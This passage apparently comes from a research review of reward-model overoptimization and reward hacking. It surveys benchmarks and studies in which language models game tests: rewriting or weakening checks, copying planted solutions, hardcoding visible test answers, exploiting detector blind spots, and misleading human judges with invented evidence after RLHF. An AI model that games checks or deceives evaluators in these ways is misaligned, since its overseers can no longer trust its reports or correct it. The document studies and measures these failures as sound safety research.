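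Shang and colleagues explain part of the problem by asking which errors affect training. Policy gradient methods such as PPO generally make an answer more likely only if its proxy score is above the policy's current average. Suppose the average is 0 and a reward model scores a good answer −2 and a bad one −1. Static accuracy counts this as an error, but neither answer will become more common. Their "harm-aware" accuracy ignores such cases. It usually predicted gold gain better than static accuracy did, though still not well.

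Some errors in a proxy reward help training. In one of their examples, the best answer has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. If the initial policy gives the mediocre answer much more often than the best one, training on the gold reward first concentrates the policy on the mediocre answer, and it can stay there for a very long time. A policy trained on a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 reaches the best answer sooner. If the experiment stops early, the policy regret of this proxy is negative.

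"Regret" also has two meanings in this literature. Wen and colleagues compare a proxy with the gold model, while Shang and colleagues compare the most accurate proxy with the best proxy available. If the gold gains are 2.0 for the gold model, 1.6 for the best proxy and 1.2 for the most accurate one, the regret is 40% by the first definition and 25% by the second.

### Judging reward models by the overoptimization they allow

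In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked for a test set that predicts the whole curve. They used mathematics problems, where the correctness of the final answer can serve as the true reward. For each of 14 public reward models, they ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024 and fitted Gao and colleagues' law to the proxy and true rewards. Their measure, γ, is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true one, and lower values are better.

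They then compared 16 ways of building a test set by how well the reward models' scores predicted γ. These five, with results for one of their two policies, illustrate their three main findings:

| Correct solution | Wrong solutions | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One from GPT-4 before alignment training | 0.03 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before alignment training | 0.18 |
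| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o answer in different styles | 0.21 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |

Correct and wrong solutions should differ in little except correctness. RewardBench's maths section, which uses the design in the first row, compares correct human solutions averaging 219 tokens with wrong machine-written ones averaging 407, so a reward model can score well by preferring short answers. Benchmarks also work better with several comparisons per problem than with one. The solutions should come from many models, because restyling one answer adds little variety.

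The consequences are large for individual reward models. The table gives their accuracy under the first and last designs, and the share of problems that the same policy solved after optimization:

| Reward model | First design | Last design | Best-of-64 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98.7% | 40.2% | 37.8% | 27.2% |
| OpenAssistant 1.4B | 95.1% | 21.4% | 26.2% | 26.0% |
| InternLM2 7B | 94.9% | 55.1% | 46.0% | 29.4% |
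| Eurus 7B | 79.9% | 37.9% | 35.6% | 29.2% |
| Skywork-o1 7B | 79.9% | 72.9% | 56.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 66.4% | 74.4% | 52.8% | 30.2% |

The OpenAssistant model looks excellent under the first design, scores below the 25% expected from guessing under the last, and produced the worst results of the six with both optimizers. The PPO column is less reliable than the others because its values span only about four percentage points and each has a standard error of about two points.

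Kim and colleagues warn against treating γ as the goal. One design with an r² near 0.9 for γ had an r² of only 0.74 for PPO results, while another design reached more than 0.83. The warning is sensible, but this evidence for it is weak because, with ten reward models, an r² of 0.74 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.93.

γ also measures something different from overoptimization as a fall in gold reward. If the proxy reward is d and the gold reward is d/2, the gold reward never falls, yet γ is 1. If the proxy reward is 0.6d and the gold reward is d(0.6 − 0.12d), the gold reward falls after d = 2.5, yet γ up to d = 3 is only 0.67.

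### Predicting results that people rated

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes as the final measure. Nine reward models each scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each reward model's preferences with DPO. They then put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes on the copies and three unmodified models.

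The trained copies scored between 1172 and 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama model. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, but within the margin of error. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results. The best single predictor was a reward model's accuracy on human-judged pairs, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. How well it ranked 20 chatbots overall had almost no predictive value. When Frick and colleagues gave more weight to a reward model's weakest categories of prompt, the correlation for accuracy rose to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area.

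With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and it was the highest of many that Frick and colleagues tried. The optimizer may also explain why accuracy did better here than in Shang and colleagues' study. In this form of DPO, the reward model labels only answers from the starting policy, not the new ones the policy learns to write, so its task is close to what static accuracy measures. Frick and colleagues also recorded the peak and final scores of best-of-32 curves, and suggest that these may matter more for methods with a higher risk of overoptimization.

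### Averages, scales and seeds

Gold reward is usually a mean over prompts, so a few prompts can dominate it, as a few extreme runs did in IHDP. Suppose remedy A raises the gold reward by 0.5 on 95 prompts and lowers it by 8 on the other five, while remedy B raises it by 0.2 on all 100. The mean gain is 0.075 for A and 0.2 for B, but A has a 95% win rate against B.

Rescaling can also reverse the order of the means. Gao and colleagues divide all gold scores by one standard deviation, which cannot change a ranking. An experimenter could instead divide each prompt's scores by the spread of scores on that prompt. If the spread is 20 on the five bad prompts and 1 on the others, the mean gains become 0.46 for A and 0.19 for B. This is reasonable if the large losses come from an arbitrary scale, but it hides real damage if the answers on the bad prompts are dangerous. Reporting the worst prompts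 alongside the mean would help readers judge which is the case. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual rewards for robots, found that a reward model's aggregate score hid its poor performance on the cases that optimization makes more common.

More prompts cannot replace more training runs. If runs that differ only in the random seed have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true difference between two remedies is also 0.1, each remedy needs eight runs before the difference is twice its standard error. Kim and colleagues redrew some of their wrong solutions with a new seed and got nearly the same correlations, but this tested only the choice of solutions. Shang and colleagues did three runs per combination, which is better than the single runs behind many curves but still few for detecting small differences.

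### Rankings that change with the measure

The clearest reversals are between static accuracy and results after optimization, as with the OpenAssistant model. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges were likewise more accurate than their answer-only judges but usually produced lower peak gold ratings.

Changing the optimizer can also change how reward models rank. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models built from a different base model than the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but lagged under PPO. Among six better-matched reward models, benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, while PPO results ranged only from 59.5 to 60.4.

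The KL penalty is the best-documented example of a remedy whose apparent value depends on the measure. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty did not improve gold reward at equal KL, and it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. But, like early stopping, it could leave gold reward higher at the end of a long run.

Shang and colleagues' result is more robust. Harm-aware accuracy generally kept its advantage over ordinary accuracy when they changed the gold model, the prompts or the test set, and when they replaced gold reward with win rates from a GPT judge.

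## Programmed tasks with planted loopholes

When a program computes the true reward, the experimenter must introduce the misspecification, either by writing a faulty proxy or by planting a loophole. The damage is then easy to measure, but it reflects the fault the experimenter chose to build.

### Nine hand-written proxies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt made an early systematic attempt in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four environments: simulators of traffic, a pandemic and diabetes treatment, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy they trained policies of very different sizes, with the largest having a hundred to ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger policies tended to earn more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases they earned less true reward. The result depended on the kind of fault:

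| Fault in the proxy | Example | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right goals, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Different measure of the same goal | Average speed instead of commuting time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Measurement of only part of the system | Speed near the merge only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Other gains in capability had similar effects. When the self-driving cars could control their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. In Riverraid, one proxy gave smooth movement too little weight. With that proxy, using larger policies didn't lower the true reward, but training for longer first raised it and then lowered it.

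The five falls show that a more capable policy can do worse under a plausible proxy, and the four that were sudden show that good results with small policies do not guarantee good results with larger ones. But five out of nine is not an estimate of how often this happens, because the count would probably have been lower if all nine proxies had used wrong weights.

Whether an exploit raises the proxy reward also depends on details of the environment. Larger policies in the traffic simulator blocked the on-ramp, which raised the average speed only because the highway cars far outnumbered those on the ramp. Suppose 20 highway cars drive at 20 metres per second when others merge and at 25 when nobody does. Blocking one car on the ramp raises the mean speed from 20 to 23.8, but blocking ten lowers it from 20 to 16.7, so the exploit would then reduce the proxy reward.

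One proxy turned out to be harmless. It rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. More capable agents shot less but survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Some agents, however, earned a high proxy reward through a loophole that Pan and colleagues had not planted, a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

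### A number puzzle with two ways to pass

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which the proxy and the true reward can both be computed exactly and with little compute. The model must reach a target number using each of a few given numbers once. For example, it can reach 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. One file contains the puzzle with a blank for the answer, and a second contains a program that checks the answer. The model can rewrite both files.

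The proxy reward is 1 if the check passes, and the true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. A hack is a run with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A model can hack the task by weakening the check or by making the puzzle easier.

Training had two stages:

1. **Imitation.** OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed the check, as developers commonly do, and trained smaller models to imitate them. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks that o4-mini had produced without any prompting to cheat.
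2. **Reinforcement learning.** The smaller models then practised on 4,000 new puzzles and received the proxy reward plus a basic reward for correct formatting.

When Khalifa and colleagues skipped the first stage, only two of eight models learned to hack. With both stages, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B started reinforcement learning with hacking rates near zero and ended above 96%, but Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

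Removing the 190 hacks gave the clearest evidence that they mattered. Without them, Qwen2.5-7B hardly hacked during the same reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues also fixed the imitation data at 2,000 solutions and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. A larger share led to earlier hacking in all three models tested. Even with the smallest share, just 100 hacks, Llama 3.2 3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80%, though it had stayed below 20% after seeing 190 hacks among 15,599 solutions. The share of hacks therefore seems to matter more than their number, at least for this model.

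Khalifa and colleagues then tested the trained models on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They showed the models up to three tests per exercise and hid the rest. They counted a solution as a hack if it wrote the answers to the visible tests into the program instead of solving the problem. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 3% before any training to 38% after both stages for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4% to 41% for its coding version. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after imitation and 17% after reinforcement learning. The rates were lower on harder problems from the website LeetCode.

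The carry-over is notable because Qwen2.5-7B had learned to disable the check in the puzzle task, but on HumanEval the models used a different exploit, copying visible answers. The size of the effect is less certain. An AI judge identified the hacks, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial. The percentages cover only passing solutions, so they would also rise if training made honest solutions rarer. Both tasks are short Python problems with visible tests, so the result does not show that the hacking spreads to other kinds of work.

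### Counting hacks by finished models

Other benchmarks count how often finished models hack. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests of programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions, which leaves no honest way to pass. It tells the model to follow the instructions and counts any pass as cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses contest problems that are mostly solvable, but leaves the tests where the agent can read and edit them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses longer jobs, such as building a data pipeline, with the kinds of shortcuts that ordinary test set-ups offer: the agent can access the grader's files, and nothing enforces some of the steps.

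Two related benchmarks contain planted loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds four kinds of loophole to a collection of text games and calls the result Hack-Verifiable TextArena. An agent can find a file with the answer, exploit a bug in the rules, read its opponent's instructions, or edit them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) adds a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks.

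| Benchmark | Detector | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | Any pass on contradictory tests | GPT-5 cheated on 76% of repairs to real software and 2.9% of contest problems |
| EvilGenie | Held-out tests, file checks and AI judges, then human review | 0.7–2.1% on 145 clear problems, 22–44% on nine with faulty tests |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | Fixed rules applied to a log of commands and file access | 0–13.9% across 13 models |
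| Hack-Verifiable TextArena | Automatic flag when an agent uses a planted loophole | 8.5–28.5% across 12 models |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench | Monitor on the planted files | 23–48% across five agents without a warning |

These rates are not comparable, partly because the benchmarks count different things. TextArena counts a session of three games as hacked if the agent hacks in any of them, so a 10% chance per game would give 27% per session if the games were independent. The benchmarks also define hacking differently. In EvilGenie, Claude Code hacked 2.1% of the clear problems, but another 20.7% of its programs worked only for some inputs. Gabor and colleagues class those as misaligned but not as reward hacking. Counting them as hacks would raise the rate to 22.8%.

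Even the ranking of models changes between benchmarks. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni also ran four of their five agents on ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. All four cheated on 78–100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks and at most 2% of the EvilGenie tasks. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the terminal tasks but least often on ImpossibleBench.

Within a single benchmark, a model can also exploit one loophole often and another rarely. In TextArena, GPT-5.4 mini never opened the hidden answer file but used the planted bugs in 40% of sessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of using the bugs (8%) but one of the highest rates of reading its opponent's instructions (34%). Across the 12 models, the correlation between the rates of opening the answer file and using the bugs is about 0.01. With so few models and sessions, a moderate correlation could still exist, but the data don't support a single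 underlying tendency to hack.

The mix of tasks can affect the measured hacking rate more than the choice of model. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) tested 17 models on 38 tasks and found hacking in 30.5% of cases on research-pipeline tasks and 2.9% on more specific ones. The same models would therefore have a hacking rate of 5.7% on a suite with 10% pipeline tasks and 27.7% on one with 90%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, advises against pooling different kinds of hack into one rate. It recommends that researchers report what they counted, whether the model could inspect the tests, how many independent runs they made, how they decided what was a hack, and whether the behaviour continued once they closed the loophole.

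### What moves the rate

The visibility of a loophole has the largest measured effect on hacking. In one TextArena experiment, Roth, Samanta and colleagues varied how well they hid the file containing the answer to a word puzzle. At the easiest level they told the agent where the file was, and at the hardest they encrypted it and buried it among decoys. Hacking fell as the answer became harder to reach. Two models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, hacked in every run at the easiest level and never at the other levels.

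A hacking rate is the chance of finding a loophole multiplied by the chance of using it once found. A rate of 20% could come from an agent that always finds the loophole and uses it one time in five, or from one that finds it one time in five and always uses it. The second agent will hack much more when it gets better at searching. A low rate on a well-hidden loophole is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour.

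Restricting access can also prevent hacking directly. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models' legitimate performance on the original tasks also got worse. Making the tests readable but not editable preserved that performance but stopped only some of the cheating. Thaman reduced hacking from 6.5% to 0.8% with stricter checks, protected files and less access, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after).

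Instructions matter a great deal for some models. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni gave their agents increasingly specific warnings about the planted folder:

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any hacking vulnerability | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid any information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
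| Do not open solution or test files | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Do not read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

The general warning in the second row is the most relevant to practice, because a developer cannot name a loophole nobody has discovered. It roughly halved hacking for four of the agents. Gemini's apparent increase could be chance, since it is only about 1.6 standard errors.

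In ImpossibleBench, changing the prompt's wording cut GPT-5's cheating on one set of contest problems from 92% to 1%. For o3, the same change cut it from over 85% to 33%. The strictest prompt forbade cheating and also told the model to stop and point out any faulty test. Having an honest alternative to cheating seems to matter in itself. On repairs to real software, GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one, but letting it hand the task back to a human brought the rate down to 9%. The same option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

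Other instructions had weaker effects. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, a prompt about validity reduced hacking by Claude Opus 4.6 by 5.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 10.6). In TextArena, threatening to replace agents if they lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini hacked less when threatened.

Some violations may come from the model misunderstanding the rule. In Ghosh (2026), *Signed RL Environments*, three Claude models had to replace a leaked password-like key without opening other services' secrets. They broke the rule in 11 of 24 runs by searching broadly for the leaked key. When Ghosh restated the rule at the search step and explained that it covered such searches, they broke it in none of 24 runs.

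Models hack more often when tasks are harder in most of these benchmarks. Thaman made a harder version of each task, which about doubled the typical number of steps in an honest solution, from 12 to 23, but left the shortcuts unchanged. Hacking rose for all 13 models, for example from 0.9% to 4.1% for GPT-4o and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%. That increase alone could be chance, but an increase in all 13 models is very unlikely to be. TextArena and Terminal Bench show the same trend.

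ImpossibleBench found the opposite, with models cheating more on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easier. The two findings are compatible because ImpossibleBench tasks cannot be solved honestly at any difficulty. In the other benchmarks, a harder task takes more work to solve honestly, while the shortcut stays the same. In ImpossibleBench, a harder task may instead require more work to cheat on, since the agent still has to understand the code well enough to pass the other tests. The detector also counts only successful cheating, so it misses failed attempts.

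Whether models hack less when they suspect a test is largely unmeasured. Thaman's instructions do not mention evaluation, but Thaman did not study whether models recognized that they were being evaluated. In BAITBENCH, agents identified the shortcut or questioned its validity in 59.3% of 681 hacked runs, but this does not show that they suspected a test. Warnings make the question harder to answer, because an agent warned about a possible leak has both an instruction to avoid it and a reason to suspect a trap. A folder labelled as containing the solutions might look like bait even without a warning. Separating the two effects would require changing only the signs that the task is a test, while keeping the loophole and the rules fixed.

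### Exploits the detector misses

A detector built for one loophole counts every other exploit as honest behaviour. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni acknowledge this limit in their own monitor. It checks only the planted files, so an agent that passes by exploiting some other weakness "is recorded as not hacking", and their reported hacking rates are lower bounds.

A lower bound can be misleading when used to compare remedies. Suppose that in 100 runs an agent uses the planted loophole 30 times and an unknown one 10 times. A remedy cuts use of the planted loophole to 5 runs, but in 20 of the 25 runs where the agent stops using it, the agent switches to the unknown one. The measured rate of loophole use falls from 30% to 5%, while the true rate falls only from 40% to 35%.

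Unknown exploits turn up in such environments, as the Riverraid bug shows. In EvilGenie, three of Claude Code's partial solutions passed every visible and held-out test, so only reading the code revealed that they were incomplete. The 11 rule violations in Ghosh's study did not change the final state of the system, so a grader that checked only that state would have missed them all.

Checking a sample by hand helps only if the sample is large. Thaman reviewed 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no hacks. But if 6% of all unflagged runs contained a hack, a sample of 50 would contain none about one time in twenty. Missed hacks would then be nearly as common as detected ones, which had an overall rate of 6.5%. Thaman's smallest rates are also hard to interpret. Each model attempted ten instances of six steps in each family of tasks, so a single hack should produce a rate of about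 1.7%, yet the paper lists rates as low as 0.3%.

Comparing the proxy with an exact true reward can detect hacks that nobody anticipated. In Countdown-Code, any pass without a solution to the original puzzle counts as a hack. ImpossibleBench has a similar advantage, and its transcripts contained several methods besides editing the tests. But this comparison misses hacks that produce the right answer. An agent that copies the solution from the planted folder in Terminal Bench completes the task, so its true reward is 1, and only the file monitor can detect the copying.

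The monitor can overcount hacks, because it records that the agent opened a file, which does not prove that the agent cheated. The note in the planted folder describes the contents but does not forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The benchmark counts this as a hack, although many employers would accept it. ImpossibleBench can also overcount. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, a few programs still passed, mostly because they tolerated unexpected inputs.

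### Remedies for known loopholes

Researchers who build a loophole know where it is, what it looks like and which behaviour does not trigger it. A remedy can unintentionally depend on that knowledge.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) propose that an agent check experiences before learning from them. When a reward differs from what the agent predicted, the method simulates further training with and without the new experience and scores both policies by the agent's current estimate of reward. It discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks with added false rewards, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward.

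The method needs initial data without hacks. For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected this data in versions with the loophole removed, which requires knowing the loophole in advance. For the robots, random movements were enough, because the researchers had designed the false rewards so that random movements would rarely trigger them. An exploit common enough to appear in the initial data would look like normal success. Opryshko and colleagues describe the experiments as a demonstration across several kinds of hack, not a controlled benchmark.

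*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* proposes optimizing a model's written instructions instead of its parameters, then deleting any instruction that describes a hack. This reduced hacking and raised the true reward. But the researchers chose hacks that a model can carry out without reasoning, because they expected written instructions to reveal those better than the model's reasoning would. In the main experiments, they also told the model editing the instructions which hack to remove. The results support the method for hacks of this kind that someone has already identified, but provide little evidence about more complicated ones.

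Thaman's stricter environment has the same limitation, because the rules that measured the improvement cover the same broad categories of exploit the changes were meant to block. Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models find subtler exploits. Ghosh tests each grader against scripted cheats, which must all score 0, and adds a new cheat whenever someone finds another loophole. This prevents old mistakes from returning, but the list can include only cheats someone has thought of.

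A fairer test would have one group develop a remedy and another supply the loopholes, much as the organizers of the causal inference competition supplied data sets that the entrants had not seen. Countdown-Code comes closest so far. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for hacked puzzles during training, which requires only a program that detects changes to the files. They then tested Qwen2.5-7B on problems where the usual hack was to copy visible answers, which that program would not detect. The largest penalty lowered the share of hacks from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on the LeetCode problems. A remedy can therefore reduce an exploit it was not built for, but 15% is still five times the model's rate on HumanEval before training.

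## Do the findings hold with human judges and in real training?

A synthetic finding matters in practice only if it holds with human judges and in real training. In a few studies, people judged the outputs of policies as they were optimized against a reward model. Since 2025, laboratories and outside evaluators have also published records of reward hacking in models that were not built to demonstrate it.

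### Early tests with people

Researchers observed overoptimization in language models two years before Gao and colleagues simulated it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI used PPO to train models to summarize Reddit posts, with a reward model learned from labellers' comparisons of summaries.

To find out how far optimization could go, the researchers trained several policies against an early version of the reward model, each with a different KL penalty. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the posts' authors. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. One policy reached a KL divergence of 250 nats, far beyond anything best-of-n can reach.

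The rise and fall seen with a gold model therefore reproduces a result already known from human judges. This is some evidence that the design is sound, but weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

Stiennon and colleagues also optimized a programmed proxy, ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. Under best-of-n, human preference peaked sooner with ROUGE than with the learned reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE also agreed less with labellers as the policies improved. It agreed with them on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from a model trained only on demonstrations, but on about 50%, no better than chance, for summaries from the model trained with human feedback. The learned reward models agreed with labellers on 62% of the latter comparisons. Tang and colleagues found that a proxy becomes less accurate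 as the policy moves, and these results show a similar decline when humans are the judges.

Collecting such curves is slow, so in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic looked for a faster check. They split their human comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then trained each policy against a reward model from the first half and scored the results with reward models from the second. The reward models and policies came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

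The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the second reward model gave lower scores than the first. Larger reward models were more robust, as in the synthetic experiments. But a widening gap does not mean the answers got worse, and no person judged them. Both reward models also learned from the same group of crowdworkers and may fail in the same way, so Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive.

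Bai and colleagues did ask crowdworkers to judge other policies. The policies improved substantially during training, but by less than the reward model predicted. Much of the shortfall arose because the conversations were different. During training, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the human test the models being compared wrote every reply. When they applied the reward model to the crowdworkers' conversations, its predictions came much closer to the human results. A gold-model experiment that draws its training and test prompts from the same source cannot reveal this kind of error.

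In another of their human comparisons, crowdworkers preferred best-of-n answers more as n rose from 1 to 4, 16 and 64, using a 52-billion-parameter reward model. This fits the synthetic result that a large proxy remains reliable under light selection. They also compared policies from two training runs that differed only in the reward model's data. Both reward models were trained on about 44,000 comparisons, but one used only original comparisons, while two thirds of the other's involved answers from improved systems. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, which is good evidence that labelling answers from better policies helps with real people too.

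### What newer human ratings add

Few studies still plot human-judged quality over the course of training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* explains that people cannot score outputs quickly enough to follow a training run, so its test outside the synthetic setting compared a few saved checkpoints by win rate.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, found a way to use ratings that people have already given. Their method starts with a fixed collection of texts, each rated by several people, and gradually gives more weight to the texts with high proxy scores. The average human rating of the reweighted collection shows what mild optimization would achieve. If K is the KL divergence from equal weights, they prove that for small K the gain is approximately

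A√K + BK.

A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings times the standard deviation of the human ratings. B depends on how people rate the texts at the extremes of the proxy's scale. With a correlation of 0.5, a standard deviation of 1 and B = −0.5, a divergence of 0.1 nats gives a gain of 0.22 − 0.05 = 0.17 points. Two proxies with the same correlation can have different values of B, so correlation alone does not determine the gain.

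This formula has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n law, with α = A and β = −B. Choi and colleagues derived it from the first two terms of an expansion, so almost any well-behaved proxy will follow it near the starting point. It also gives a finite initial slope in √K, unlike Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning.

Choi and colleagues tested their method on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They estimated A and B from 30% of the texts and predicted the curve for the other 70%. Their predictions were more accurate than those based on A alone. In most tests the proxy was one human rater and the gold standard was the average of the others, but the method also worked with GPT-4o as the proxy.

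The tests stopped at K = 0.1 nats, though, which is below even the 0.19 nats of best-of-2. They therefore confirm the start of the curve but don't reach the region where overoptimization usually appears. A policy the researchers trained with DPO achieved about half the gain of ideal reweighting at the same KL. That experiment used a fixed reward model as the judge, so we don't know whether people would have seen the same shortfall.

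In Frick and colleagues' Chatbot Arena experiment, RewardBench scores poorly predicted how people rated the trained policies, another result consistent with the synthetic experiments.

### Did ordinary training teach models to mislead people?

If optimization can exploit a reward model, it might also exploit the people whose choices the reward model imitates. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this happens under a standard training process, without anyone intending it. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

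Wen, Zhong and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One version used a reward model trained on human evaluations of such arguments, and another used a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs, and the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

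The model answered the reading questions and wrote the programs both before and after training with PPO. Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Neither group knew whether the work came from before or after training.

| Setting | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Judges' error rate, before and after |
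|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. With the specific reward model, the judges did worse than chance. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. Rewarding correctness directly produced models that misled people far less.

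Other researchers later inspected the code and found that the training setup was unusual. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the model received only the first few hundred. By GPT-4o's estimate, 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples lacked the information needed to choose the right answer. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the text.

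This left little room for honest improvement. If 13% of the questions are answerable, a model that gets all of those right and guesses the rest will score 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5, or about 57%. The original model already scored about 52%, so it could gain much more reward by learning to persuade than by learning to read better.

The critics then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, and the proxy reward rose with it. In another run, they kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts but shortened the passages again. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The model therefore failed to learn the task because text was missing, but the apparent hacking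 also depended on Llama 2, the original prompts or both.

The critics re-analyzed only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. For programming, they found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that a limit on output length may have encouraged dense code, but they did not rerun the training. They also accept that optimizing for human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

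The original researchers replied that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate judges who don't have time to check a long text. They put the flaws in the reward deliberately, but they still call the behaviour unintended because they neither rewarded nor requested deceiving people.

The human measurements are still valid, and they show that these trained models misled these judges more often. The reading experiments do not show that ordinary training has this effect, because a developer who wanted correct answers would normally supply the text that contains them. This criticism applies less to the programming result, but its reward was also a designed proxy, a program with a known weakness. Judges in the reading experiments had three minutes for a 5,000-token passage, which would require reading more than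 1,000 words a minute, so they had to depend on the model's argument. Even with human judges, the results depended partly on the data-generating process, including how much text the model received, what the reward could check and how long people had to decide.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had scored 99.3% (chance is 50%) on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code on cue. It did little better than chance on the new coding model, whose training may have been unusual but whose misbehaviour nobody had planted.

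### Reward hacking in real training and use

AI laboratories have recorded reward hacking while training models they later released. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects many examples. In one, a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models then mentioned these creatures more often, and the behavior spread when OpenAI used some of their answers to train further models. This case resembles the synthetic experiments in which a reward model overrates an incidental feature, except that here nobody chose the feature.

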